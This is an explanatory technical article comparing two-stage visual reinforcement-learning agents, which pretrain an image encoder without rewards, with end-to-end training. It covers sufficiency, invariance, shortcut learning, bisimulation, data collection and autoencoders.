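# Learning a visual representation before learning a policy: two-stage agents compared with end-to-end reinforcement learning

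## What a two-stage visual agent is

A two-stage visual agent is a computer program that learns to act from camera images in two steps. It first learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, without any information about which situations are good or bad. It then learns by trial and error which action to take for each list. The main alternative, end-to-end reinforcement learning, trains the whole path from pixels to action at once, using only success at the task as the training signal. Researchers have built both kinds of agent for toy cars, robot arms and video games since the early 2010s, and they still disagree about which performs better when the scene changes.

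### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment, such as a real room, a simulator or a game. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a single number that measures how well the agent is performing.

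In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a program to play Atari 2600 games. The observation was the screen, the actions were the legal moves in the game, and the reward was the change in the score. A single frame does not show which way a ball is travelling, so each observation held the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. An observation therefore contained 28,224 numbers, most of which had little bearing on the next move.

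Rewards often arrive late. In an Atari game the payoff for an action may come thousands of steps afterwards, so an agent that chased only the next reward would play badly. It aims instead at the return, which Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

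Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the current return. The policy π is the rule that picks the action, and learning means changing the policy to maximize the expected return. Many algorithms train a policy network, called the actor, and a second network, called the critic, which estimates the expected return from a given situation.

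### Where the reward gradient goes

An agent that works from images has two parts. The encoder E turns the observation o into a code z, and the policy turns the code into an action a:

a = π(E(o))

The formula leaves out that most policies output probabilities and draw the action from them. It also fits an end-to-end agent. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) points out that such an agent implicitly learns a mapping from pixels to a compact code on its way to the action, even if nobody separated the two parts. The two designs differ in which training signals may change E.

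Both parts are usually neural networks, functions with a great many adjustable weights. Training defines a loss, a number to make small, and computes its gradient, which gives for every weight the change that lowers the loss fastest. Call the encoder's weights φ, the policy's weights θ, and the loss that falls as the return rises L_RL. In one common family of methods, which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, summarise, the update follows the average of

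∇ log π(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q is the return to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V is the return to expect from the policy's usual behaviour there. If the action does better than usual, the difference is positive and the update makes that action more likely. The encoder's weights affect the action only through the code, so the reward gradient reaches them by the chain rule:

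∂L_RL/∂φ = (∂L_RL/∂z) · (∂z/∂φ)

End-to-end reinforcement learning gives the encoder little information to learn from. At each step a single number, Q − V, scales the whole update, and from that update the encoder has to learn what matters in thousands of pixels. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, note that the image encoder held over 90% of their agent's weights, and that fitting such a large network to a scarce reward takes a great deal of experience.

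A designer can leave that channel open, close it, or add a second source of gradient. Four arrangements cover most of the literature.

| Arrangement | Encoder at the start of policy training | What changes the encoder during policy training | Where the reward gradient goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Random weights | L_RL | Policy and encoder |
| Frozen two-stage | Weights from reward-free training | Nothing | Policy only |
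| Pretrained and fine-tuned | Weights from reward-free training | L_RL | Policy and encoder |
| Joint, with an auxiliary loss | Usually random weights | L_RL plus a reward-free loss | Policy and encoder |

In the frozen arrangement, the designer first trains φ on a task that needs no rewards, such as rebuilding the image from the code, and then freezes it. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, write this condition as ∇φ L_RL = 0, meaning that the gradient computation stops at the code. Freezing the encoder also saves computing time, because their algorithm passes over each batch of experience several times and can compute each image's features once and reuse them on every pass.

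Fine-tuning begins the same way, but training on reward then updates the encoder too, which can refine or overwrite what the encoder learned beforehand. A fine-tuned agent is still a two-stage agent because its encoder learned without rewards before the policy did.

Joint training has no separate first stage. The encoder is trained on the sum L_RL + λ·L_aux, where λ weights the auxiliary loss. UNREAL, by Jaderberg and colleagues, is a well-known example. One of its auxiliary tasks is learning to change the pixels in each patch of the screen as much as possible, which doesn't require the game's score. UNREAL is only partly reward-free, because other terms in the loss, such as the prediction of the next reward, do use the score.

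Some real systems don't fit neatly into these categories. Yarats and colleagues let the critic's gradient into the encoder but block the actor's, because they found that the actor's gradient hurt performance. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021) keep training the encoder while the policy learns, but only on a reward-free loss. Reward still influences their encoder indirectly, because the improving policy determines which images the agent collects.

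### Other uses of the word "decoupling"

Stooke and colleagues use "decoupling" to mean training E separately from π, which is the sense that matters here. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, instead use it to mean giving the policy and the value function separate networks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) study the same split in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, and find that the actor's network comes to specialise in information about actions and the critic's in information about value and how the environment changes. Reward can shape every layer of both networks, starting from the pixels, so an agent with a decoupled actor and critic may be entirely end-to-end. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses the word to mean learning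 how the environment responds to actions separately from learning any particular task.

Marangola and colleagues use similar terms differently. Their "two-phase" method trains a teacher policy on information available only in the simulator, such as an object's exact pose, and then trains a student to imitate the teacher from images. Their "one-phase" method has no teacher and uses reinforcement learning to train a policy from images, which it processes with a frozen, pretrained encoder. Because the encoder is trained before the policy, this report counts the "one-phase" agent as a two-stage agent.

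### Three claims for the design

Echchahed and Castro say that a good learned representation improves sample efficiency, performance and generalisation. These are separate benefits, and an agent can improve on one without improving on the others.

*Faster learning* means reaching a given score with less experience. The argument is that images are plentiful and rewards are rare, so an encoder that doesn't need rewards can start learning immediately. Stooke and colleagues saw this in a laser-tag game where an agent acting at random almost never tags an opponent. The end-to-end agent's average score stayed at zero. But opponents were often in view, and an encoder trained without rewards learned the relevant features. The agent then began to score.

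*A higher final score* means better performance at the end of training, and the case for this advantage is weaker. An encoder trained without rewards gets no signal about which details the task depends on. Yarats and colleagues say that learning a policy on a fixed code "leads to suboptimal policies". They also show how much a good code could help. On a simulated walking task, one standard algorithm scored 974 after 1,000 episodes when it received the body's joint positions and velocities directly, but only 33 after the same number of episodes when it received images. Using encoders trained without rewards, Stooke and colleagues later matched, nearly matched or beat end-to-end training in every continuous-control and 3D-maze environment they tried and in five of eight Atari games, though their agent did clearly worse in Breakout and Space Invaders.

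*Better transfer to changed scenes* requires a different test. The agent learns its policy in a source domain and then acts in a target domain where the task is the same but the images differ, for example in colour, in lighting, or because they come from a real camera instead of a simulator. If the agent gets no further training in the target domain, this is called zero-shot transfer. Higgins and colleagues argue that an encoder shaped by reward is likely to overfit to the source domain, because it can use any visual detail that happens to predict reward there. Speed and final score in the source domain cannot settle whether they are right, because an agent might learn quickly and reach the top score there but still fail when the colour of a wall changes.

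Transfer to a changed scene is also different from transfer to a changed task. Yarats and colleagues found that reusing an encoder from the walking task helped new agents a good deal in learning to stand and to run, but all three tasks look the same on camera. The result supports reusing an encoder under new rewards, but the experiment did not test new lighting. The question that matters most in what follows is whether two-stage agents hold up better in scenes they did not train on.

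### From slot cars to large image encoders

The two-stage design began as a way to make learning from images possible. Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, explain that reinforcement learning at the time could handle only a few input numbers, so programmers wrote image-processing code to extract them, and the agent learned its policy from those numbers. They replaced the hand-written code with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers, in this case two, and to rebuild the image from them. They tested it in a small grid world, shown to the agent as a noisy image of 900 pixels, where each step outside the goal subtracted one point from the score. Within 500 episodes the agent reached an average score of −5.42, less than half a point below the best possible, and it did almost as well (−5.53) when a video camera filmed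 the grid on a monitor. Their algorithm retrained the encoder every few episodes and then relearned the policy from stored experience, so it was not strictly two-stage.

The next task was driving a slot car. In a 2008 version, the controller received the car's position directly, according to Riedmiller's web page *data efficient rl*. In 2012, Riedmiller, Lange and Voigtländer used camera images instead. *Autonomous Learning of Features for Control* (Milano and Nolfi, 2020) describes this work in three phases. First, the car circled the track at a low, constant speed while a camera above it recorded images. An autoencoder then learned to compress those images into a code. Finally, a policy network learned to set the car's speed from the code, with rewards for going fast without crashing. A single image cannot show how fast a car is moving, and Lange and Riedmiller had already suggested also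 giving the policy the previous code, or the difference between the two codes.

In 2013, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues turned the field from two-stage agents to end-to-end learning. It learned to estimate the return of each action directly from the screen, with the same network design and settings for seven Atari games. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. Mnih and colleagues, who included Riedmiller, contrasted this approach with the autoencoder work. They argued that a network trained end-to-end may learn features directly relevant to telling good actions from bad ones, while an autoencoder has no such guidance. A 2015 version played 49 games. According to Stooke and colleagues, learning the features and the policy together has been standard practice ever since.

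Some researchers continued to train encoders separately; Finn and colleagues used one on real robots in 2015. The approach became prominent again in 2017, when Higgins and colleagues gave a new argument for it, chiefly that it could improve transfer. They proposed DARLA, an agent that learns to see before it learns to act. A year later, the agent in Ha and Schmidhuber's World Models drove a simulated racing car using a code from a separately trained encoder.

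Large image encoders, already trained by others on far more pictures than any one robot could collect, have since revived the question. Marangola and colleagues froze one of these, DINOv3, and trained policies for a robot arm entirely in simulation. They froze it partly for the reason given in 2017, that an encoder that keeps learning in the simulator may specialise in the look of simulated images. The policies worked on a real arm and succeeded more often than those trained with the teacher-and-student method, but the comparison did not include an end-to-end agent.

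Other recent results are mixed. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), an agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder succeeded in 72% of trials at the first level of changed appearance, compared with 52% for the same learning algorithm without the encoder. Agents with two other frozen encoders reached at most 47% and 35%. In *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), freezing the vision encoder of a robot model cut its success rate by 40%, although that model learned from recorded demonstrations rather than from reward.

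## What the encoder must keep, and which images it should learn from

A policy trained on a frozen encoder's output can respond only to differences the encoder preserves. If the encoder discards information the task requires, further training on reward cannot recover it. If the encoder keeps too much, the policy may come to depend on details that change in the target domain. Before training the policy, the designer therefore has to choose a training loss and a set of images that avoid both problems.

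### Sufficiency and invariance

A code is *sufficient* for a task if no two observations that need different actions share a code. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, give the example of a self-driving car whose code leaves out the colour of the traffic light. No policy built on that code can drive safely. In symbols, for any two observations o₁ and o₂,

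E(o₁) = E(o₂) ⇒ π\*(a|o₁) = π\*(a|o₂)

where π\* is the best policy for the task. Rakelly and colleagues also define a stricter condition, under which two observations may share a code only if every action has the same expected return in both. Suppose that turning left is the best action in two situations, but leads to a return of 10 in one and 1 in the other. The weaker condition lets the encoder merge them and the stricter one does not. This matters because a code can be good enough to express the best policy and still prevent a learning algorithm from finding it. Under the stricter condition Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does converge to the best policy.

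A code is *invariant* if it stays the same when things that do not matter to the task change. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) splits each scene into a task-relevant state and noise, such as a video playing behind a simulated robot. The noise changes by its own rules and never affects the reward. The ideal encoder gives two observations the same code exactly when their task-relevant states are the same, which makes it both sufficient and invariant. Either property is easy to get alone. An encoder that copies the whole image is sufficient, and one that always outputs zero is invariant.

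Training without rewards does not guarantee that an encoder will keep what a task needs or discard what it doesn't, because the loss is the same whatever the task. Suppose a kitchen robot may later have to fetch either the red cup or any cup. Training on images of the kitchen produces one encoder for both jobs. If its code leaves out colour, the robot cannot do the first job, but if the code includes colour, it is not invariant for the second. Autoencoders can make both mistakes. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* that an autoencoder has to keep the shapes of clouds and buildings to rebuild the image, while the same loss may drop a small object that the task depends on.

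### Oranges in blue rooms, apples in red rooms

Even a sufficient code leaves a problem, as a small example shows. An agent enters a room with one fruit, which it can take or leave. Taking an orange earns +1, taking an apple earns −1, and leaving the fruit earns 0. During training, every orange is in a blue room and every apple is in a red room. After training, the oranges are in red rooms and the apples are in blue rooms.

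| Scene | Reward under "take what is orange" | Reward under "take what is in a blue room" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: orange, blue room | +1 | +1 |
| Training: apple, red room | 0 | 0 |
| After the swap: orange, red room | +1 | 0 |
| After the swap: apple, blue room | 0 | −1 |

If both fruits are equally common, each rule earns an average of +0.5 in training, so the training rewards don't distinguish between them. After the swap, the first rule still earns +0.5 and the second earns −0.5.

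The usual argument for two-stage transfer is that an encoder which separates the factors of a scene protects the policy from the irrelevant ones. So take the best code one could hope for, a disentangled code of two numbers. The first, f, is +1 for an orange and −1 for an apple. The second, r, is +1 for a blue room and −1 for a red one. A simple policy takes the fruit when

w_f·f + w_r·r > 0

In training, f and r are always equal, so the sum is (w_f + w_r)·f, and every pair of weights with a positive total earns the full reward. After the swap, r equals −f, so the sum becomes (w_f − w_r)·f and the policy succeeds only if w_f is larger than w_r. With the separated code, the policy can ignore the room, but it may still learn to rely on it.

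Gradient descent does not help. Because f and r are equal throughout training, their weights receive identical updates, so a policy that starts with both weights at zero ends with w_f = w_r. After the swap, its weighted sum is exactly zero for every fruit. The result is worse if the encoder records the room as +3 or −3, which is plausible because a room fills far more of the image than a fruit. The weight on the room then grows three times as fast as the weight on the fruit. The sum is proportional to (1 + 9)·f in training and to (1 − 9)·f after the swap, so the policy gets every fruit wrong.

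Roboticists call this shortcut learning. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) defines the desired policy as one that satisfies P(a|u,v) = P(a|u), where u is the feature that determines the right action and v is one that merely accompanies it. A shortcut can arise when v is easier to learn than u, even if u predicts the right action better. In the fruit example, the two predict it equally well, so the policy relies on whichever is easier to learn.

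A designer who knows that rooms don't matter can try to remove them from the code. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to produce the same "content" code for an image and an altered copy. They make the copy by laying another picture over the image or passing it through a random filter. A second loss stops the encoder from discarding everything by requiring that its full output be recoverable from the content code and a separate "style" code. But choosing an alteration means guessing what the task doesn't need. A filter that changes colours would train the encoder to ignore the difference between an orange and a red apple. Wang and colleagues also note that a robot's shadow might remain in the content code although it is useless for control, so they add a third loss that trains the encoder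 to make the next content code predictable from the current one and the action.

### Encoder failure and policy failure

If an agent takes the wrong fruit after the swap, either the encoder or the policy may be at fault. If the first-stage images showed only oranges in blue rooms and apples in red ones, one number is enough to tell the scenes apart, and a compact code may use only one. An orange in a red room is then out of distribution for the encoder as well as the policy, and its code could be anything. Training on more images, without rewards, can fix the encoder.

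Now suppose the first stage included all four combinations. The encoder handles an orange in a red room correctly, and its code contains both the orange and the red room. The scene is out of distribution only for the policy, which has never earned a reward in such a room, so more images won't help. Either the policy has to be trained with rewards from crossed scenes like this one, or the designer has to remove the room from the code.

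A probe, a small model trained to identify the fruit from the code, can separate these cases. If the probe succeeds in the swapped rooms while the agent takes the wrong fruit, the problem is in the policy. The probe's training data must include crossed scenes, because a probe trained only on the original pairs may learn to identify the room instead of the fruit, for the same reason as the policy.

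The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They counted these runs separately from failures of skill, in which the agent died or got stuck; a raw success rate would not have distinguished the two. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a program making random rightward moves and jumps. The experiments do not show whether the fault lay in the agent's vision or its choice of actions, because reward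 had trained both together, and the network may never have represented the coin.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies a similar test to robots that follow written instructions. In training, each instruction tends to appear with a particular visual cue. The test pairs instructions with cues that usually went with other instructions. It reports the success rate and the share of episodes in which the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue. No episode can count towards both. In the fruit example, taking an apple from a blue room would count as a shortcut, and bumping into the wall would be an ordinary failure.

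### What reward-free losses guarantee

Rakelly and colleagues studied reward-free losses that maximise mutual information and worked out which ones lead to sufficient codes. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In the table, z is the code, a is the action, and k is a number of time steps.

| Loss | Quantity it maximises | What the code may lose |
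|---|---|---|
| Forward | I(zₜ₊₁ ; zₜ, aₜ) | Nothing needed for a reward that depends on the state |
| State-only | I(zₜ₊ₖ ; zₜ) | Things that the next action will decide |
| Inverse | I(aₜ ; zₜ₊ₖ given zₜ) | Things outside the agent's control |

The forward loss trains the encoder so that the code and the action together predict the next code. Rakelly and colleagues prove that the best code under this loss is sufficient, in the strict sense, for every reward that depends only on the state. If the code and action predict what comes next as well as the full state would, they predict later rewards, and therefore the expected return, equally well. The proof assumes that the data reach every state and that the networks can fit any distribution. The result can fail if the reward depends on the action.

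The state-only loss leaves out the action, so an encoder trained with it can merge situations in which the agent needs to act differently. In a small example, the agent moves from either A or B to C or D, and only D gives a reward. The first action leads to D from A, and the second action leads to D from B. If the data come from random actions, A and B each lead to C and D equally often, so a code that merges A and B scores as well on the loss as one that separates them. With the merged code, the agent got half the best possible return.

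The inverse loss trains the code to identify the action that led from one observation to another. The code can then discard much of the irrelevant background, but it can also discard important things the agent cannot influence, such as a traffic light. Training the code to predict the immediate reward as well does not fix this, because two situations with the same code may give the same reward now and lead to different rewards later.

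Rakelly and colleagues then tested these predictions in a game where a paddle moves left and right to catch a falling fruit. They collected 50,000 transitions with random actions, trained one encoder on each loss, froze it and trained a policy on its code. The inverse encoder recorded the fruit's position poorly, since the fruit falls the same way whatever the paddle does, and its policy learned more slowly and reached a lower final score. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, and a probe could read the gripper's state from the state-only code no better than chance. The forward encoder worked in both versions, and its policies did at least as well as those trained end-to-end. With randomly coloured circles in the background, end-to-end training did poorly and the gap between sufficient and insufficient codes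 widened.

A forward code can leave out noise drawn independently at each step, but it is not invariant, because it must keep everything predictable, including a background that moves in a regular way. The forward encoder still worked when the circles bounced around the screen, but Rakelly and colleagues expect that it could lose the fruit if the background were busier and the network were too small to represent both.

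A more recent proposal tries to get invariance without a reward by changing how the agent behaves while it collects data. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) trains an agent to acquire a set of behaviours whose outcomes are as distinguishable as possible, a goal known as empowerment. A second network, which includes the encoder, predicts which behaviour the agent was following from the start and end of an episode. Noise that the agent cannot affect does not help this prediction, so the code can leave it out. In three simulated environments with added noise, changes to the real state moved the code at least about a thousand times as much as changes to the noise, and policies trained on the frozen code received much more reward than policies trained on the raw noisy input.

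Bastankhah and colleagues prove that such a code keeps everything relevant to control if the environment is deterministic and well connected. They define "relevant to control" as what the agent can change and whatever affects how those things change. In the paddle game, the agent cannot change the falling fruit, and the fruit does not affect how the paddle moves. The proof therefore does not cover the fruit, even though the whole reward depends on it.

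### Learning from video without actions

The forward and inverse losses both need a record of the agent's actions, which ordinary video lacks. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) examines when video alone is enough. It compares autoencoders with forward modelling, which predicts a later frame, and temporal contrastive learning, which predicts whether two frames come from the same stretch of video. It also distinguishes noise that is new in every frame, such as camera grain, from noise that continues from one frame to the next, such as geese walking through the background.

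When grain is the only noise in the videos, Misra and colleagues prove that forward modelling and temporal contrastive learning can both recover the underlying state from a manageable number of videos. The proof assumes that any two states differ in what tends to follow them. This rules out the example with situations A and B, so the result does not contradict the finding that state-only losses are insufficient. Whether autoencoders can also recover the state is still an open question.

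Misra and colleagues prove that when the background moves by itself, no amount of video can guarantee a compact code that is good enough for the policy. They imagine a screen that shows N × N identical mazes, each with its own moving figure. The agent will later control only one of these figures. Video without actions gives no way to identify the right maze, so a safe code has to record them all. If each figure can stand in ten places, a 3 × 3 grid of mazes has a billion possible states, while the task needs only ten.

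The experiments used a small grid world and two shooting games built on the video game Doom, with ten coloured diamonds drifting across the image. Each encoder was frozen before the policy was trained. Temporal contrastive learning failed completely, probably because the diamonds' predictable motion was enough to match frames. Forward modelling still worked but scored much lower in the grid world, and it got worse as the diamonds grew in size or number. Without diamonds, the autoencoder did well in a shooting game and badly in the grid world. ACRO, which uses recorded actions and an inverse loss, was the strongest method throughout.

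ACRO's success is surprising because an encoder trained with an inverse loss discarded the fruit in the paddle game. The results probably differ because of what the agent can affect. In the grid world, the image is centred on the agent, so turning or moving changes where the goal appears, and in the shooting games a shot removes the monster. In the paddle game, moving the paddle does not affect the fruit. An inverse loss looks like a good choice when the agent's actions affect everything that matters for the task, and a dangerous one otherwise.

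### Grouping situations by future reward

Since the task determines what is relevant, one could use the reward to decide which observations share a code, as in *bisimulation*. Two situations are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to bisimilar situations with the same probabilities. Two views of a road are bisimilar if they differ only in their clouds, but not if they differ in the traffic light, even when the immediate rewards are equal, because driving on has different consequences.

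Exact matches are rare in practice, so researchers use a distance:

d(o₁, o₂) = maxₐ [ (1 − c)·|R(o₁, a) − R(o₂, a)| + c·W(P₁, P₂) ]

R is the immediate reward, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of what follows action a in each of the two situations. W measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn P₁ into P₂, with d as the distance between situations. The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

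Zhang, McAllister and colleagues turned this into a method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains the encoder so that the distance between two codes matches an approximation of d. They prove that merging situations within a distance ε changes the best achievable return by at most 2ε/((1 − γ)(1 − c)). The bound is loose because it equals 20,000ε when γ and c are both 0.99.

On simulated control tasks, a method that reconstructs images generally did best with plain backgrounds, but DBC did better when natural video played in the background. On a simulated highway, a DBC agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an end-to-end agent. A DBC agent trained with simple moving circles in the background also coped with natural video without further training.

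Bisimulation needs rewards, so an encoder trained with it falls outside the two-stage design as defined here. The encoder is also tied to its task. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues expect an encoder trained for walking to work for running but not for picking up objects, since objects never affected the walking reward. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) addresses another difficulty, rare rewards. If every reward in the data is zero, a distance of zero between all situations satisfies the formula, so the encoder can represent them all identically.

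Bisimulation does not solve the problem of the fruit and the rooms either. The true distance between an orange in a blue room and an orange in a red room is zero, but the training data contain no orange in a red room. A code that keeps only the room matches the distances between the training scenes as well as one that keeps only the fruit.

Luo and colleagues have since tested five bisimulation-style methods in 370 combinations of task and noise, with much less favourable results. DBC consistently did worst, while a plain end-to-end agent was competitive. The greyscale video backgrounds that earlier papers relied on were not much harder than plain ones. Luo and colleagues also measured how well each encoder filtered out noise, by testing whether observations with the same state but different noise had closer codes than observations picked at random. Encoders trained only on a bisimulation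 loss filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next code. Adding the bisimulation loss to this prediction loss generally didn't help.

All the methods performed poorly when trained with one still picture in the background and tested with another. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in a still image. If the background never changes during training, the training images contain no evidence that it can change, whichever loss is used.

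### Which images to collect

Most of the guarantees above assume that the first-stage images cover every situation the policy could reach. Misra and colleagues' bound on encoding errors for forward modelling is proportional to 1/(η²·√n), where n is the number of videos and η is the rarest reachable state's share of the data at its time step. Halving η therefore means sixteen times as many videos are needed for the same guarantee, and if a reachable state never appears, there is no guarantee.

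*Random actions* are the simplest source of training images. They were enough in the paddle game, because a randomly moving paddle sometimes catches the fruit. They fail where progress takes skill. If a door opens only after 20 correct choices among three actions, a random agent gets through about once in 3.5 billion attempts, so the encoder gets no training images of the room behind it. The policy may then improve steadily until it reaches the door and stall there. To confirm the cause, the designer can check whether the encoder's loss is much higher on images from the new room.

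*Scripted collection* gives the designer direct control over the training images. The slot car's slow laps, for example, showed the encoder every position on the track. But anything the designer forgets to vary, such as the lighting or the camera position, stays constant. The encoder may then perform very well on held-out images from the same script but fail on a cloudy day, so the held-out images should come from a separate session.

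*Exploratory collection* trains a policy to seek out varied situations, using a reward unrelated to the task. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) rewards an agent for spreading its visits widely and compares this method with five earlier exploration methods. The agent often visited the goal during exploration, even without a task reward. The paper uses exploration to give a later policy a better start, but the same exploration could also collect images for a two-stage agent.

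An exploring agent that is rewarded for new images instead of new situations can get stuck in front of a flickering screen, because it always sees something new there. It then collects many images from very few places. Empowerment should be less prone to this problem, because the agent has no control over the screen.

Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) note in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* that broad exploration produces a representation that can serve a family of tasks, but that much of the data covers situations any one task will never need. They usually collected data with random actions and froze the encoder before training the policy.

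*Expert collection* reaches the situations that random actions miss, but it has gaps elsewhere. An expert in the fruit example never walks up to an apple, so the encoder's training images show apples only from a distance. A new policy makes mistakes that the expert never made, and the resulting images are out of distribution for the encoder. An agent with this problem does badly from the start of training, before it reaches anything difficult. Expert data also do not fix a bad loss. When Rakelly and colleagues collected the paddle data with the best policy instead of random actions, the inverse loss still gave an insufficient code.

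Expert demonstrations also reflect the experts' habits. In a robot experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the demonstrations showed two ways of taking a book from a shelf, each more common with one background colour. Tested against a white background, the robot often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book lay on top, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. After the experimenters identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded 84% of the time. This robot learned by imitation, but an encoder trained on the same recordings would be exposed to the same correlation between background and method. With an inverse loss, if the collector's actions depend even partly on the background, the background also enters the code because it helps to predict those actions, as Bastankhah and colleagues found for one such method.

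When two factors always occur together, more data of the same kind do not help the encoder tell them apart. If every orange so far has been in a blue room, a few images of oranges in red rooms do more to reduce the ambiguity than a million more in blue rooms. Higgins and colleagues planned DARLA's first-stage images with this in mind. The variation need not span the full range. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained on CoinRun levels with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% learned to find it anywhere in the level. Those agents were trained with rewards, so the result supports variety in the second stage as well as the first.

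Another way to get variety is to pretrain on images from outside the environment. Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, use ordinary photographs, arguing that images from the target environment alone limit generalisation and require extra interaction. Photographs break up many of the coincidences found in a single environment, but they may not show the objects the task depends on. The paper's agent keeps training the encoder's last layer during policy learning so that the encoder can adapt.

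If no single collection of images covers everything, the designer can repeat the first stage: train an encoder, train a policy, use the policy to collect new images from places the earlier data missed, and train the encoder again. According to Zhang, Satija and Pineau, updating both parts together can make the code more compact and better focused on the task, but training may become unstable because the data shift with the policy and the codes shift with the encoder. After an encoder update, a policy trained on the old codes may receive different numbers for the same scene, and its score drops immediately. Relearning the policy after each update, as Lange and Riedmiller did, avoids this.

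As a policy improves, the data it collects also becomes less varied. If an agent always takes the same route to the orange, every landmark along that route predicts the reward. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows that this effect, known as policy confounding, can make an agent fail once it leaves its usual paths. Updates based on the advantage, the difference Q − V, reduce the problem for the policy because they give less weight to actions that are already likely under the policy. These updates don't help an encoder trained without rewards, so a designer who repeats the first stage should keep the earlier, more varied images in the training set.

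## Encoders trained to rebuild the image

The slot car, Lange and Riedmiller's grid-world agent and DARLA all used an encoder trained to rebuild images. This training needs only images, because each image is its own correct answer. Its weakness is that the usual loss counts every pixel equally, while a policy may depend on only a few.

### The plain autoencoder

An autoencoder pairs the encoder E with a decoder D, which turns the code z of an image o back into an image ô. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared error, summed over the pixels i:

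L = ‖o − D(E(o))‖² = Σᵢ (oᵢ − ôᵢ)²

*Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) starts from a simple version in which the encoder is a single layer, z = s(Wo + b). W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and s squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The decoder has the same form. Modern versions stack many layers. After training, the designer discards the decoder and uses the code as the policy's input.

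If the code has as many numbers as the image, the network can copy every pixel and reach zero error without learning anything about the scene. Designers therefore usually make the code much smaller. *Autoencoder-augmented Neuroevolution for Visual Doom Playing* (2017) describes an agent for the video game Doom whose encoder compresses 57,600 pixel values into 128 numbers. A small code can't hold everything in the image, so the network learns to keep the information that most reduces the squared error.

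Training an encoder to rebuild images can prioritise the wrong features, even for recognising objects in photographs. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) splits images into components that account for most of the variation in the pixels and components that account for little. The low-variance components were more useful for telling objects apart, but the autoencoder learned them last. Its features therefore kept improving for recognition long after the rebuilt images looked good.

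### Repairing damaged images

The denoising autoencoder of Vincent and colleagues prevents copying in a different way. Before each training step, a random process damages the image, producing õ. The network receives the damaged image, but the loss compares its output with the original:

L = ‖o − D(E(õ))‖²

Vincent and colleagues set a fixed share of an image's pixels, chosen at random, to zero. Another option is to add a small random number to every pixel. The damage happens only in training, and the policy later receives the codes of intact images.

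Training an autoencoder to repair damaged images teaches it how pixels are related. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in the training images. A plain autoencoder with a large enough code can copy each one separately without learning that they match. If one of them is blank, however, the network can only restore it from its neighbour, so it has to learn the relation between them. Random noise has the same effect. If the damaged values are 0.52 and 0.46, the best repair for both is close to the average, 0.49. In real images the relations involve many more pixels, such as those along the edge of a table.

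For small Gaussian noise of variance σ², there is a formula for what an ideally trained network does, and *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) illustrates it on two-dimensional data:

D(E(o)) − o ≈ σ² · ∇ log p(o)

Here p(o) is how likely the image is under the training data. The correction points towards the nearest likely image, so the network has to learn what likely images look like. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent et al., 2010) found that denoising autoencoders learned detectors for edges in photographs and for pen strokes in handwritten digits, while ordinary autoencoders did not.

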